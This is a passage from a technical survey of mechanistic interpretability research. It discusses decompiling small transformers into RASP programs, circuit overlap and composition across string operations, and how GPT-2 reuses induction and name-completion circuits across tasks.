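The compiled weights still differ from those of a trained model. Tracr's variables never share dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. The models also lack layer normalization, a rescaling step that standard transformers apply before each component. A method could therefore succeed on compiled models because every variable is easy to see, but fail on a trained one.

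Researchers have also made the weights more realistic while keeping the program known. Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed and penalizing any departure from the original model's outputs or layer-by-layer values. The compressed models dropped features that the program did not need and stored the less important ones in superposition. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a method for telling whether two models use the same algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and used a technique from Gupta and colleagues (2024) to generate 100 variants of each. The variants had different architectures and weights but had to keep the original algorithm,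 and all were at least 96% accurate.

Such benchmarks can show that a method works. But a person chose the algorithm in each, so the benchmarks provide no evidence about which algorithms training produces or whether those algorithms consist of recognizable parts.

### Short programs and longer inputs

There is indirect evidence that training sometimes produces short programs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will generalize to longer ones if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task. They wrote such programs for tasks including counting, finding the most common token and copying a string without repeated tokens.

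The natural explanation is that the successful models have learned the short program, which works at any length, while the others have learned shortcuts that work only at the lengths seen in training. Testing this requires extracting the program from the model, since the existence of a program for a task doesn't show that a model runs it.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from transformers trained by standard methods. Earlier researchers had recovered programs from models built with Tracr, or had trained modified transformers designed to be easy to read. Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole model as a very long program, then remove the parts it doesn't need.

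### An exact translation

The target language, D-RASP, keeps RASP's operations, but "select" produces numerical scores instead of yes-or-no marks, and "aggregate" applies a softmax to those scores. D-RASP also has a "project" operation that turns a variable into logits.

The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the input, the vector at position i is

x(i) = E · token(i) + P · pos(i)

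Here token(i) is a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the token, pos(i) identifies the position in the same way, and E and P are the model's tables of token and position vectors. An attention head in the first layer scores a pair of positions by x(i)ᵀ · QK · x(j). Substituting the sum for x gives four terms:

token(i)ᵀ · (Eᵀ QK E) · token(j)

token(i)ᵀ · (Eᵀ QK P) · pos(j)

pos(i)ᵀ · (Pᵀ QK E) · token(j)

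pos(i)ᵀ · (Pᵀ QK P) · pos(j)

Each expression in brackets is a fixed matrix computed from the weights, and each term becomes one "select" line. The first matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. The model's internal dimensions, which usually have no individual meaning, no longer appear.

The head's output splits in the same way, into OV · E times the weighted average of the token lists plus OV · P times the weighted average of the position lists. The program stores the two averages as variables, which give the share of the head's attention that went to each token and to each position. Later layers repeat the procedure with more variables, and each MLP block becomes an element-wise operation.

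Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which depends on all the terms of the sum at once, so the terms can't be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that fixed scaling factors can replace the division without noticeably changing what the model does. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned trained language models to run without the varying divisor and found little loss in performance. Under this assumption, Huang and colleagues proved that the translation reproduces the model's input-output behaviour exactly. They have to test whether a given model satisfies the assumption.

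### Sixteen million lines

The first program is enormous because it needs a separate variable for every route through the model. In a layer with four attention heads, each existing variable can skip the heads or pass through any of them, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Each result can then skip the MLP block or pass through it, which doubles the number again. Every head also needs a "select" line for each pair of variables. Huang and colleagues' formula gives these numbers for a four-layer model:

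| Stage | Variables at the start | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

The total is 16,201,616 lines for a model that only finds the most frequent letter in a string, compared with 56 lines for a one-layer model that does the same task.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the model. A closed gate replaces what would have passed through it with a constant. They train the gates and constants together, penalizing both the number of open gates and any difference between the pruned model's output probabilities and the original's. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines of the program. They then divide the surviving connections into separate routes, and finally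 into separate "select" terms, so they never have to write out the full program.

They also try to replace each MLP block that has several inputs with a sum of smaller single-input blocks, which they train to imitate the block being replaced. The final program can therefore contain pieces that the original network did not, and the evidence that it describes the network comes from agreement in their behaviour.

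Huang and colleagues measure that agreement as the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every scored position. A single discrepancy in an output of 100 tokens makes the whole input a mismatch. They count decompilation as successful if some program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest such program.

The last step makes the remaining lines readable. Huang and colleagues wrote a library of simple matrices and functions, such as "the key equals the query", "the key is one position before the query" and "keep only the largest value". They substitute these for the learned versions wherever the match stays high enough. They call these primitives, but most are much smaller than the primitives in the catalogue of known mechanisms, and induction alone takes several of them.

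### Copying a string, line by line

The clearest result comes from a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to copy a string in which no token repeats. For example, given a start marker, 1 3 4 2 and a separator, the model should output 1 3 4 2 and an end marker. After it has written 1 and 3, the sequence has eight positions: the start marker, 1, 3, 4, 2, the separator, 1 and 3. The seven lines of the extracted program do the following at position 8.

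| Line | Operation | Result at position 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the position immediately before | Position 7 |
| 2 | Copy the token found there | "Preceded by 1" |
| 3 | Select positions whose preceding token equals the current token | Position 4, which line 2 labelled "preceded by 3" |
| 4 | Copy the token found there | 4 |
| 5 | Raise that token's logit | The logit of 4 rises |
| 6 | Add fixed amounts that favour the end marker | The end marker rises a little |
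| 7 | Apply the softmax | The model writes 4 |

Lines 1 and 2 are a previous-token head, and lines 3 to 5 are an induction head. The program also shows how the two heads connect. Line 3 uses the output of line 2 as its key, which is the K-composition that Elhage and colleagues found in language models. The method was not designed to look for induction. The library contained the two comparisons that induction uses, but pruning had already isolated the connections before anything was replaced. The finished program matches the trained model on 94% of inputs.

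The program needs more than induction to start and stop copying. When the current token is the separator, a special rule in line 3 looks for the token after the start marker, which is the first one to copy. After the final 2, line 4 retrieves the separator, because the separator followed 2 in the input. Line 5 ignores markers, so the fixed preference in line 6 makes the model write the end marker. The whole task is therefore one known primitive plus a small amount of task-specific structure, so the extra description s in the earlier length calculation is short but not zero.

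Models for two related tasks use variations of the same mechanism. One model copies strings backwards, and it retrieves the token before the earlier occurrence instead of the one after it. The other copies strings in which tokens repeat but pairs of adjacent tokens do not, and it matches on two tokens instead of one.

### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with one to four layers, on 28 tasks. Eleven were algorithmic, such as sorting and addition. The other 17 were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and the model had to predict at each step which symbols the rule allowed next. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, they took the model that did best on longer inputs and counted it as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

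| | Models that generalized | Decompiled | Models that did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The program of 16,201,616 lines shrank to three. The first line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the frequency of each letter. The second turns these frequencies into logits, and the third applies the softmax. The 56-line program for the one-layer model shrank to the same three lines. The longer program was so long mostly because the notation writes out every possible route, so the fact that both programs reduce to the same three lines is more informative than the size of the reduction.

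These results support the link between short programs and generalization, but the link is weaker than it appears in the table. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten more models that differed only in their random starting point. On one counting task, only one of the ten models generalized, so even when a task has a short program, training may not find it. On copying with unique pairs, all ten models generalized, but they could turn only seven into programs. On a task that interleaves three strings of 0s and 1s, they turned two models into programs although neither generalized.

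The failures are also hard to interpret. The three algorithmic tasks without a recovered program were copying with free repetition, parity and binary addition. The addition model was right on only half of the inputs even at the training lengths, so a matching program would have had to reproduce its mistakes. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, and required a program to match them only up to that length. Three of the models could then be decompiled. The failure of the other three suggests that some models solve a task reliably by a method that can't be written as a short program.

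Program recovery failed for the five formal languages even though the models were perfectly accurate at every length tested. A fixed scaling could not replace these models' layer normalization. When Huang and colleagues pruned the models with normalization left in place, most still needed a large share of their connections. For one of the five languages, theory predicts that no program exists in C-RASP, a counting version of RASP that earlier work had tied to generalization. Huang and colleagues suspect that their tests for that language were too easy to expose the model's errors.

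Three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention, so these successes can't test whether a model composes its parts. In one of them, a run of a's comes before a run of b's, then c's, d's and e's, and the program is a table of which letter may follow which.

The additional models showed that a program can be more stable than a circuit. Ten models that find the most frequent letter gave seven different pruned graphs but only one program, because a program does not record which head or layer performs a step. In at least one case, though, the algorithm changed during training. An early version of the model that copies strings with unique pairs compares the current token and the previous token separately and adds the two scores. The final version uses an MLP block to combine three tokens into a single variable and compares these combined variables. Accuracy hardly changed between the two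 versions, so the task alone does not determine how the model uses its parts.

### Learned operations that remained

Most programs were short, but the library replaced only 34% of their "select" operations, 30% of their "project" operations and 19% of their MLP operations. For the rest, Huang and colleagues kept a learned matrix or function, simplified the matrices where they could, and interpreted what remained by looking at its inputs and outputs.

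For example, the hand-written sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts how many numbers are no larger than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The trained model instead writes one number at a time. Its attention head gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the last one written. If the input is 10 15 4 9 and the model has just written 9, the head attends mostly to 10 and less to 15. An MLP block then turns this preference into a definite choice. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads out and the same block produces the end marker.

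Neither the matrix of scores nor the MLP block matched a library entry. The program has five lines, but one of them contains a table of more than 22,000 learned numbers. "Prefer the next larger number" summarizes the table well, but someone had to work that out by inspecting the table, and the summary alone has not passed the 90% test. Counting lines therefore understates the length of the explanation, by an amount that depends on how regular the learned tables are.

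Bracket counting left a smaller remainder. The task is to judge strings of opening and closing brackets with at most four open at a time. The model spreads its attention evenly, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so its proportion equals the contribution of one symbol. A learned MLP function allows another opening bracket only if the proportion of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times that of the start marker. After four opening brackets, for example, the proportions are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so both sides equal 4/5 and the model correctly forbids a fifth. The function allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string if there are equally many of each.

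The averaging step also appears in the program for the most frequent letter, but the thresholds are specific to this language. Models for depths of two and twelve compute much the same thing, but they give opening and closing brackets unequal weight and correct for it later, so a description of one model does not carry over unchanged to another, even within one family of tasks.

Adding entries to the library would raise the share of operations it explains, but risks making the claim that behaviour combines known parts true by definition. One existing entry compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, and Huang and colleagues try it only on tasks with those two symbols. Replacement can also reduce accuracy. The match fell from 92% to 80% in one program for the interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% in one for counting. Both readable versions are below the threshold for success, although for each task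 another architecture gave a program that stayed above it.

### From small models to language models

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short program, because its training text is so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks, but leave this for future work. Their best evidence is that the induction heads that researchers have found in language models do what the copying program does. This shows that one subprogram occurs in both settings, but because researchers already knew about induction in language models, it does not show that the other extracted programs have counterparts there.

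Scale is a serious obstacle. By the same formula, a model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 Small would start from more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but it helps only if the early stages leave few connections. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a single token-by-token matrix would also grow to about 2.5 billion entries. In a language model, much of the information passed between components concerns grammar or facts, which a table indexed by tokens may describe poorly.

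Matching on 90% of inputs is a reasonable standard for one task, but it would be a weak basis for explaining a larger computation. If five subprograms each matched on 90% of inputs and their errors were independent, all five would match on only 59% of inputs. Errors might cancel or matter less in practice, but only a test of the combined program could show that.

The most important difference is that each of these networks learned a single task. The programs for copying and for reversal come from separate networks, but both begin by labelling each input position with the token before it. This makes it more plausible that transformers have a limited stock of natural mechanisms. It doesn't show whether one network doing both tasks would use the same heads for both or build the mechanism twice.

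## Combining the circuits of simple string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a single network on ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, and found a circuit for each to see whether the operations share parts of the network. They then joined pairs of circuits to see what the combined circuits could do.

### Ten operations in one network

The operations come from PCFG SET, a dataset that Hupkes and colleagues built to test whether networks can recombine learned rules. Each instruction consists of an operation and the symbols to edit.

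| Operation | Input | Output | Full network's accuracy | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100% | 13% |
| Echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 100% | 15% |
| Repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94% | 20% |
| Reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 99% | 16% |
| Swap | A B C D | D B C A | 100% | 16% |
| Shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99% | 16% |
| Append | A B, C D | A B C D | 85% | 34% |
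| Prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 83% | 39% |
| Remove first | A B, C D | C D | 98% | 28% |
| Remove second | A B, C D | A B | 100% | 16% |

The network has about 58 million parameters and consists of an encoder and a decoder with six layers each. The encoder processes the whole input at once, and the decoder generates the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's results.

To isolate a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues put a switch on every number that an attention or MLP block outputs. Turning a switch off replaces that number with its average over examples of the operation. They trained the switches to keep the output close to the full network's, with a penalty for each switch left on. The last column of the table gives the share of switches that stayed on.

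They measured closeness, which they call faithfulness, from the circuit's output probabilities p and the full network's probabilities q:

faithfulness = 1 − [KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)] / (2 log 2), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A faithfulness of 1 means the two outputs are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The method passed two checks. On four operations compiled with Tracr, it found exactly the neurons that the compiled programs use. On the trained network, five runs with different random seeds produced the same circuit for prepending. But a circuit's size depends on the weight given to the penalty. The circuit for repeating reaches a faithfulness of 0.95 with 20% of the activations but needs 65% to reach 0.99, so there is no obvious cutoff for which activations belong to it.

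### Shared parts and shared abilities

The circuit for repeating a string can also copy one with 90% accuracy, as expected if repeating uses the copying mechanism. However, the copy circuit never repeats a string correctly, even though repeating a string means copying it twice.

Averaging faithfulness over a whole output can hide such failures, because many operations put the same symbol in the same place. The copy circuit scores 0.64 on swapping across all tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where the correct outputs for copying and swapping differ.

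Mondorf and colleagues also measured how many activations two circuits have in common. Suppose one circuit has 10 activations, another has 20, and they share 6. Their intersection over union is 6 divided by the 24 activations that belong to at least one of the circuits, or 0.25. Their intersection over minimum is 6 divided by the 10 activations in the smaller circuit, or 0.6. Most pairs had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30, but the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

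Mondorf and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they describe the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, as largely embedded in the others. The next table lists each circuit's accuracy at copying and its overlap with the copy circuit, measured as intersection over minimum.

| Circuit | Overlap with the copy circuit | Accuracy at copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.57 | 0% |
| Echo | 0.56 | 83% |
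| Shift | 0.55 | 16% |
| Swap | 0.54 | 65% |
| Repeat | 0.42 | 90% |

The overlap is well above chance, since a random 16% of the activations would include only about 16% of the copy circuit. However, the amount of overlap does not predict which circuits can copy. The repeat circuit is the best at copying and has the least overlap, while the reverse circuit has the most and cannot copy at all. A list of shared activations evidently leaves out whatever makes those activations work as a copying mechanism.

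### What happens when two circuits are joined

Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits by taking their union, which keeps every activation that belongs to either one. They fixed all other activations at their averages for the first circuit's operation. Each arrow in the table runs from the accuracy before joining to the accuracy of the union. For the operation in the last column, the starting value is the better circuit's accuracy.

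| Union | First operation | Second operation | Another operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Repeat: 86% → 69% | Reverse: 96% → 10% | Echo: 6% → 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Swap: 94% → 60% | Reverse: 96% → 45% | Shift: 7% → 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Swap: 94% → 84% | Repeat: 86% → 0% | Reverse: 27% → 56% |
| Shift and echo | Shift: 95% → 56% | Echo: 93% → 46% | Copy: 83% → 94% |
| Reverse and echo | Reverse: 96% → 80% | Echo: 93% → 6% | Swap: 8% → about 30% |

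The jump from 6% to 78% on echoing is the most striking result, and Mondorf and colleagues take such gains as a sign of some modularity. But repeating and reversing a sequence, one after the other, would turn A B C D into D C B A D C B A, which is not echoing. The researchers tested the unions on single operations, not on nested instructions like this, so the experiment combines sets of activations rather than feeding one operation's result into another.

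The full network can already perform every operation that a union gained. Each activation that a union restores brings the circuit closer to the full network, so some abilities should return whichever activations are added. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the gain is due to the reverse circuit. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union may push the activations towards a state that the network already uses for another operation.

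The losses in accuracy are more informative. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits contains every activation in the reverse circuit, yet accuracy at reversing falls from 96% to 10%. The two circuits do not form what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, because adding one changes what the other does. Part of the loss probably comes from the fixed averages, since the first operation supplied them and had the higher accuracy in all five unions. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes.

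Wei, Dunbar and Penn ran into the same problem in HuBERT, a speech model (*CircuitTree*, 2026). They isolated 39 circuits that each detect one English vowel or consonant, using a pruning method that removes both weights and connections (Yu, Niu and colleagues, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, 2024). Simple unions of two vowel circuits did much worse than the same circuits run separately. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit in a union dominated. Even when two circuits were equally dense, a weight necessary for one could harm the other.

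They then rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix or set of connections at a time, keeping each merge only if every circuit stayed nearly as accurate as before. The merged system transcribed syllables with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the 39 separate circuits. At least some of the circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all of them shared 30.3%.

This shows that many circuits can share components if someone checks each merger, but not that the model composes them. Another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, but the researchers' own code puts the two detected sounds in that order. A single circuit can also contain two unrelated mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuits found on mixtures of two tasks. These circuits performed both tasks well, but 88–99% of their connections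 came from the two tasks' separate circuits.

### A circuit that applies functions it has never seen

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a network combines things step by step. Their transformer has two encoder and two decoder layers with eight attention heads each. Every prompt defines a few symbols as colours and gives an example of each function. For instance:

- A = red, B = blue and D = pink
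- B S D = pink blue pink

The question is what "A S B" produces. The example shows that S gives the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The network answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly. These prompts used combinations of colours and functions that did not occur in training, so the network could not have memorized the answers.

The circuit solves the problem in three stages:

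1. It replaces the colours in the example with places. Pink belongs to D, which is third in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, which is first. The pattern is therefore 3, 1, 3.
2. It assigns the same places to the new arguments. In "A S B", A is first and B is third, so red gets 1 and blue gets 3.
3. It reads off the pattern. Place 3 gives blue, place 1 gives red, and place 3 gives blue again.

In the first stage, one encoder head links each colour in the example to its symbol, and another links each colour to the function symbol. Tang and colleagues propose that comparing the positions of these two symbols gives the argument's place. In the second stage, one head sends each symbol's place in the question to its other occurrences in the prompt, and another passes that place from the symbol to its colour. In the decoder, a scanning head moves one colour along the example's output for each token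 the network writes, and collects the place attached to that colour. A final head attends to the colour with the same place in the question and copies it to the output.

This works because the network represents position and identity separately. The final head's QK matrix matches places regardless of their colours, and its OV matrix can copy any colour from any place. If the network had only joint codes such as "red in first place", it would need a separate rule for each combination of colour and place. Induction relies on a similar separation between what a head matches and what it copies.

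Tang and colleagues tested this account by editing activations. They swapped the position codes of A and B at the start of the second stage and left the scanning side unchanged. If the account is right, the final head should then pick blue instead of red. Its attention shifted as predicted, and the logits of the swapped colours rose while those of the correct colours fell. Shuffling the position codes at random did not have this effect.

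However, overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so most answers were still correct after the edit. Other heads work similarly to the final head, and removing any single head made little difference. The edit therefore confirms that the circuit uses places in the predicted way, but the circuit does not fully control the output. Tang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks out of their analysis.

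They found the same mechanism in a second network with more layers, fewer heads per layer and functions of up to five arguments. In that network, one head did two jobs that separate heads had done in the first. A description of the steps can therefore apply to another network even when a list of the heads that perform them does not.

### Whether "compose" is itself a primitive

This circuit doesn't seem to represent what S does. Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the function from the network's activations at every position, and none did better than chance. The classifiers could have missed a nonlinear representation, but the network has little need for one because the example stays in the prompt, and the circuit can use it each time it outputs a colour.

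This shortens the explanation. A function of two arguments with two to five colours in its output can follow at most 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 patterns. One description of the circuit covers all of them, with every assignment of colours to symbols, so a new function adds nothing to its length. The circuit also takes the wiring from the prompt, so w, the length of each task's wiring description in the earlier calculation, is close to zero.

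"Apply the pattern in this example to new arguments" can therefore reasonably count as a primitive, though, like induction, it is made of simpler matching and copying operations. Calling it "compose" would overstate what it does, because the task never uses the output of one function as the input of another, and Tang and colleagues expect nested functions to need a more complex circuit. The network also always treats the second symbol as the function, so accuracy fell to chance when they wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B". A primitive should also recur across tasks, but so far the evidence comes from two small networks trained on variants of one task.

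The routine also wouldn't help with the operations that Mondorf and colleagues studied. Their network receives the word "reverse" without an example, so its weights must contain what reversing means. Tang and colleagues also distinguish fixed transformations stored in a model from rules that it extracts from the prompt, and they expect larger models to use both.

### Simple skills inside complex ones

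In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for composition in GPT-2 Small, a model trained on web text rather than on exercises in combining rules. They compared three skills that seem to build on one another: receiving information from the previous token, induction, and learning from examples in the prompt. Their "inclusiveness" hypothesis is that the mechanism of a complex skill contains the mechanisms of the simpler ones.

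They traced paths, which are chains of components that pass information from layer to layer. An MLP block makes this difficult because it is non-linear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Chen and colleagues split its response to two inputs a and x:

MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + remainder

The remainder makes the equation exact, but the compared paths run only through the other terms. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever an MLP block does by combining its inputs.

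A prompt that calls for induction also triggers other processes, so Chen and colleagues compared three versions of each text. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill Path* (2024), gives the example "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", which GPT-2 Small continues with "lesson". In the background text, "The" replaces the second "chinese", which removes the repetition. The third text contains only "chinese". A path counts towards induction if it appears in the pruned circuit for the full text but not in the circuits for the other two. Chen and colleagues kept the paths that passed this test in a large share of the samples.

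They then calculated what fraction of one skill's connections also belong to another skill. The table compares ordinary circuits, from a standard pruning method called ACDC, with the skill paths they extracted using the same method. The in-context learning task is classifying film reviews. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

| Connections of | Also found in | Ordinary circuits | Skill paths |
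|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Previous token | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning | Previous token | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| In-context learning | Induction | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Greater-than | Previous token | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Greater-than | Induction | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The first skill-path figure stayed between 0.67 and 0.79 with four other pruning methods. The low overlap between greater-than and induction serves as a control, because it shows that the method does not find every skill inside every other.

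These fractions run in the wrong direction for testing inclusiveness. If induction contains the previous-token skill, most previous-token connections should also be induction connections. But the 0.74 is the share of induction connections that are also previous-token connections. If a simple skill's 100 connections all lay inside a complex skill's 400, this measure would be only 0.25. The components that receive the most paths allow a rough check in the right direction. Of the 14 such components for the previous-token skill, 5 are also on the list for induction. This is partial reuse, and much weaker evidence of containment than the 0.74 appears to be.

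Removing paths provides causal evidence. With the previous-token paths removed, GPT-2 Small gave its original answer on only 8% of the induction samples, compared with 29% with 500 random paths removed. Removing the induction paths also wiped out the previous-token skill, which should not depend on induction. In the earlier version, Chen and colleagues removed only the induction paths that the previous-token skill does not use. The model then kept its original answer on 88% of the previous-token samples, compared with 42% with 100 random connections removed. The damage therefore came mainly from the paths that the two skills share.

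Chen and colleagues also compared prompts on which induction failed with prompts on which it succeeded. The five components that lost the largest share of their paths in the failures were all major components of the previous-token skill. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if induction uses that skill's output.

The choice of samples may exaggerate how cleanly the skills separate. For the two simpler skills, Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the samples into two groups and kept the one in which the paths had stronger effects, because a model can often guess the next word without using the skill. The results therefore describe the clearest cases rather than typical text.

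### Training data built from compositions

Hupkes and colleagues designed PCFG SET to make composition prominent, and Mondorf and colleagues trained their network on about 83,000 examples that included nested instructions. Tang and colleagues trained theirs on prompts that it could answer only by recombining colours and functions. One objection is that this training produced the modularity in both networks. A model that learns from ordinary text can often do well by memorizing common combinations, and may never develop reusable parts.

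The objection is largely right about Tang and colleagues' network, but it limits the result more than it refutes it. The circuit still shows that attention heads can learn a general routine when the training requires one. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scale of a transformer's initial weights determined whether it memorized or learned rules, so training conditions clearly matter.

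The objection has less force against Mondorf and colleagues, because they found less modularity to explain away. Their training setup strongly favoured separable parts, yet joining two circuits usually damaged at least one of the original abilities. Either the network did not learn such parts or the masks failed to isolate them. Training the same network on the ten operations without nested instructions would show whether the overlap between circuits depends on composition in the data.

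Evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. The shared paths in GPT-2 Small suggest that training on text alone can produce some reuse, at least for a skill as basic as reading the previous token. There may be little reuse for higher-level skills. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found only limited transfer in five language models between the circuits for parsing sentences and those for parsing arithmetic expressions, although both tasks require the model to work out a nested structure.

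## One GPT-2 circuit used for two different tasks

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by studying a single kind of sentence. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues asked whether a larger GPT-2 model uses the same circuit to answer questions about the colours of objects. Most of the important heads were the same for both tasks, and the researchers used what they knew about the first task to correct most of the model's mistakes on the second. Later work has supported some of these findings and narrowed the scope of the rest.

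### From two mentions of "John" to "Mary"

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The table shows what the circuit's 26 heads do on one of these sentences, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Type of head | Number | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
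|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Labels "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Records where "John" first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Records the same place by another route |
| Inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Passes that record into the movers' queries |
| Mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
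| Negative mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Copies the name if the movers are missing |

The inhibition heads pass on which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by building sentences in which one was normal and the other absent or reversed. Both signals steered the mover heads away from "John", but position had the greater effect. The circuit therefore works largely by excluding a position in the text, whatever word is there. Such a routine could be useful in many tasks that don't involve names.

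The mover heads copy in an equally general way. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through only a mover head's OV matrix, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative movers lower the score of the name instead, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. McDougall and colleagues later explained the behaviour as copy suppression.

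The circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the correct name when all other heads were replaced by their average outputs, but it is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found left the circuit and the full model 3.09 logits apart, while the intact model prefers the correct name by only 3.56 logits.

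### Naming the colour of an object

In the second task, a prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. A solved example with other objects comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Small does this poorly, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first found the name-completion circuit in this model too. The main difference was that its negative mover attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which makes the correct answer more likely instead of less likely.

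They then traced the colour circuit backwards from the output by path patching. For each head, they replaced what it contributes directly to the output with what it contributes when the question is about a different object, and measured how far the preference for the correct colour fell. This identified the mover heads. They repeated the procedure to find the heads that affect the movers' queries, and then the heads that affect those. The circuit has three steps:

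1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend to the first "pencil" or the token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, content-gatherer heads collect information about the object in the question and pass it into the movers' queries.
3. The mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most.

In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. The repetition helps it rule out a name in the name task and choose a colour in the colour task.

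Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage as important. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The other seven were three inhibition heads and the negative mover, used only in the name task, and three content-gatherer heads, used only in the colour task. Two random sets of this size would share about two heads, but that comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because heads that write to the output tend to be in late layers anyway.

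The content-gatherer heads are necessary for the colour task. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

### Repairing the second circuit

GPT-2 Medium's answer was always one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only about half the time. Suppressing the two wrong colours would have fixed the errors, and the model has heads that suppress candidates in the name task.

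The inhibition heads attended to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Their effect was slightly harmful, since replacing their contribution with one from another prompt increased the model's preference for the right colour by 1–3%. The negative mover gave the colours less than 5% of its attention and most of the rest to the first token of the prompt.

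Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one.

This is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap because it tests a connection. Two tasks could depend on the same heads but connect them differently, as the overlapping string-operation circuits seem to. Based on the name task, if the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours, the mover heads should attend to those colours less, even though the mover heads are not changed directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the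 correct answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most tended to be the ones that had mattered most to the output before (a rank correlation of 0.69).

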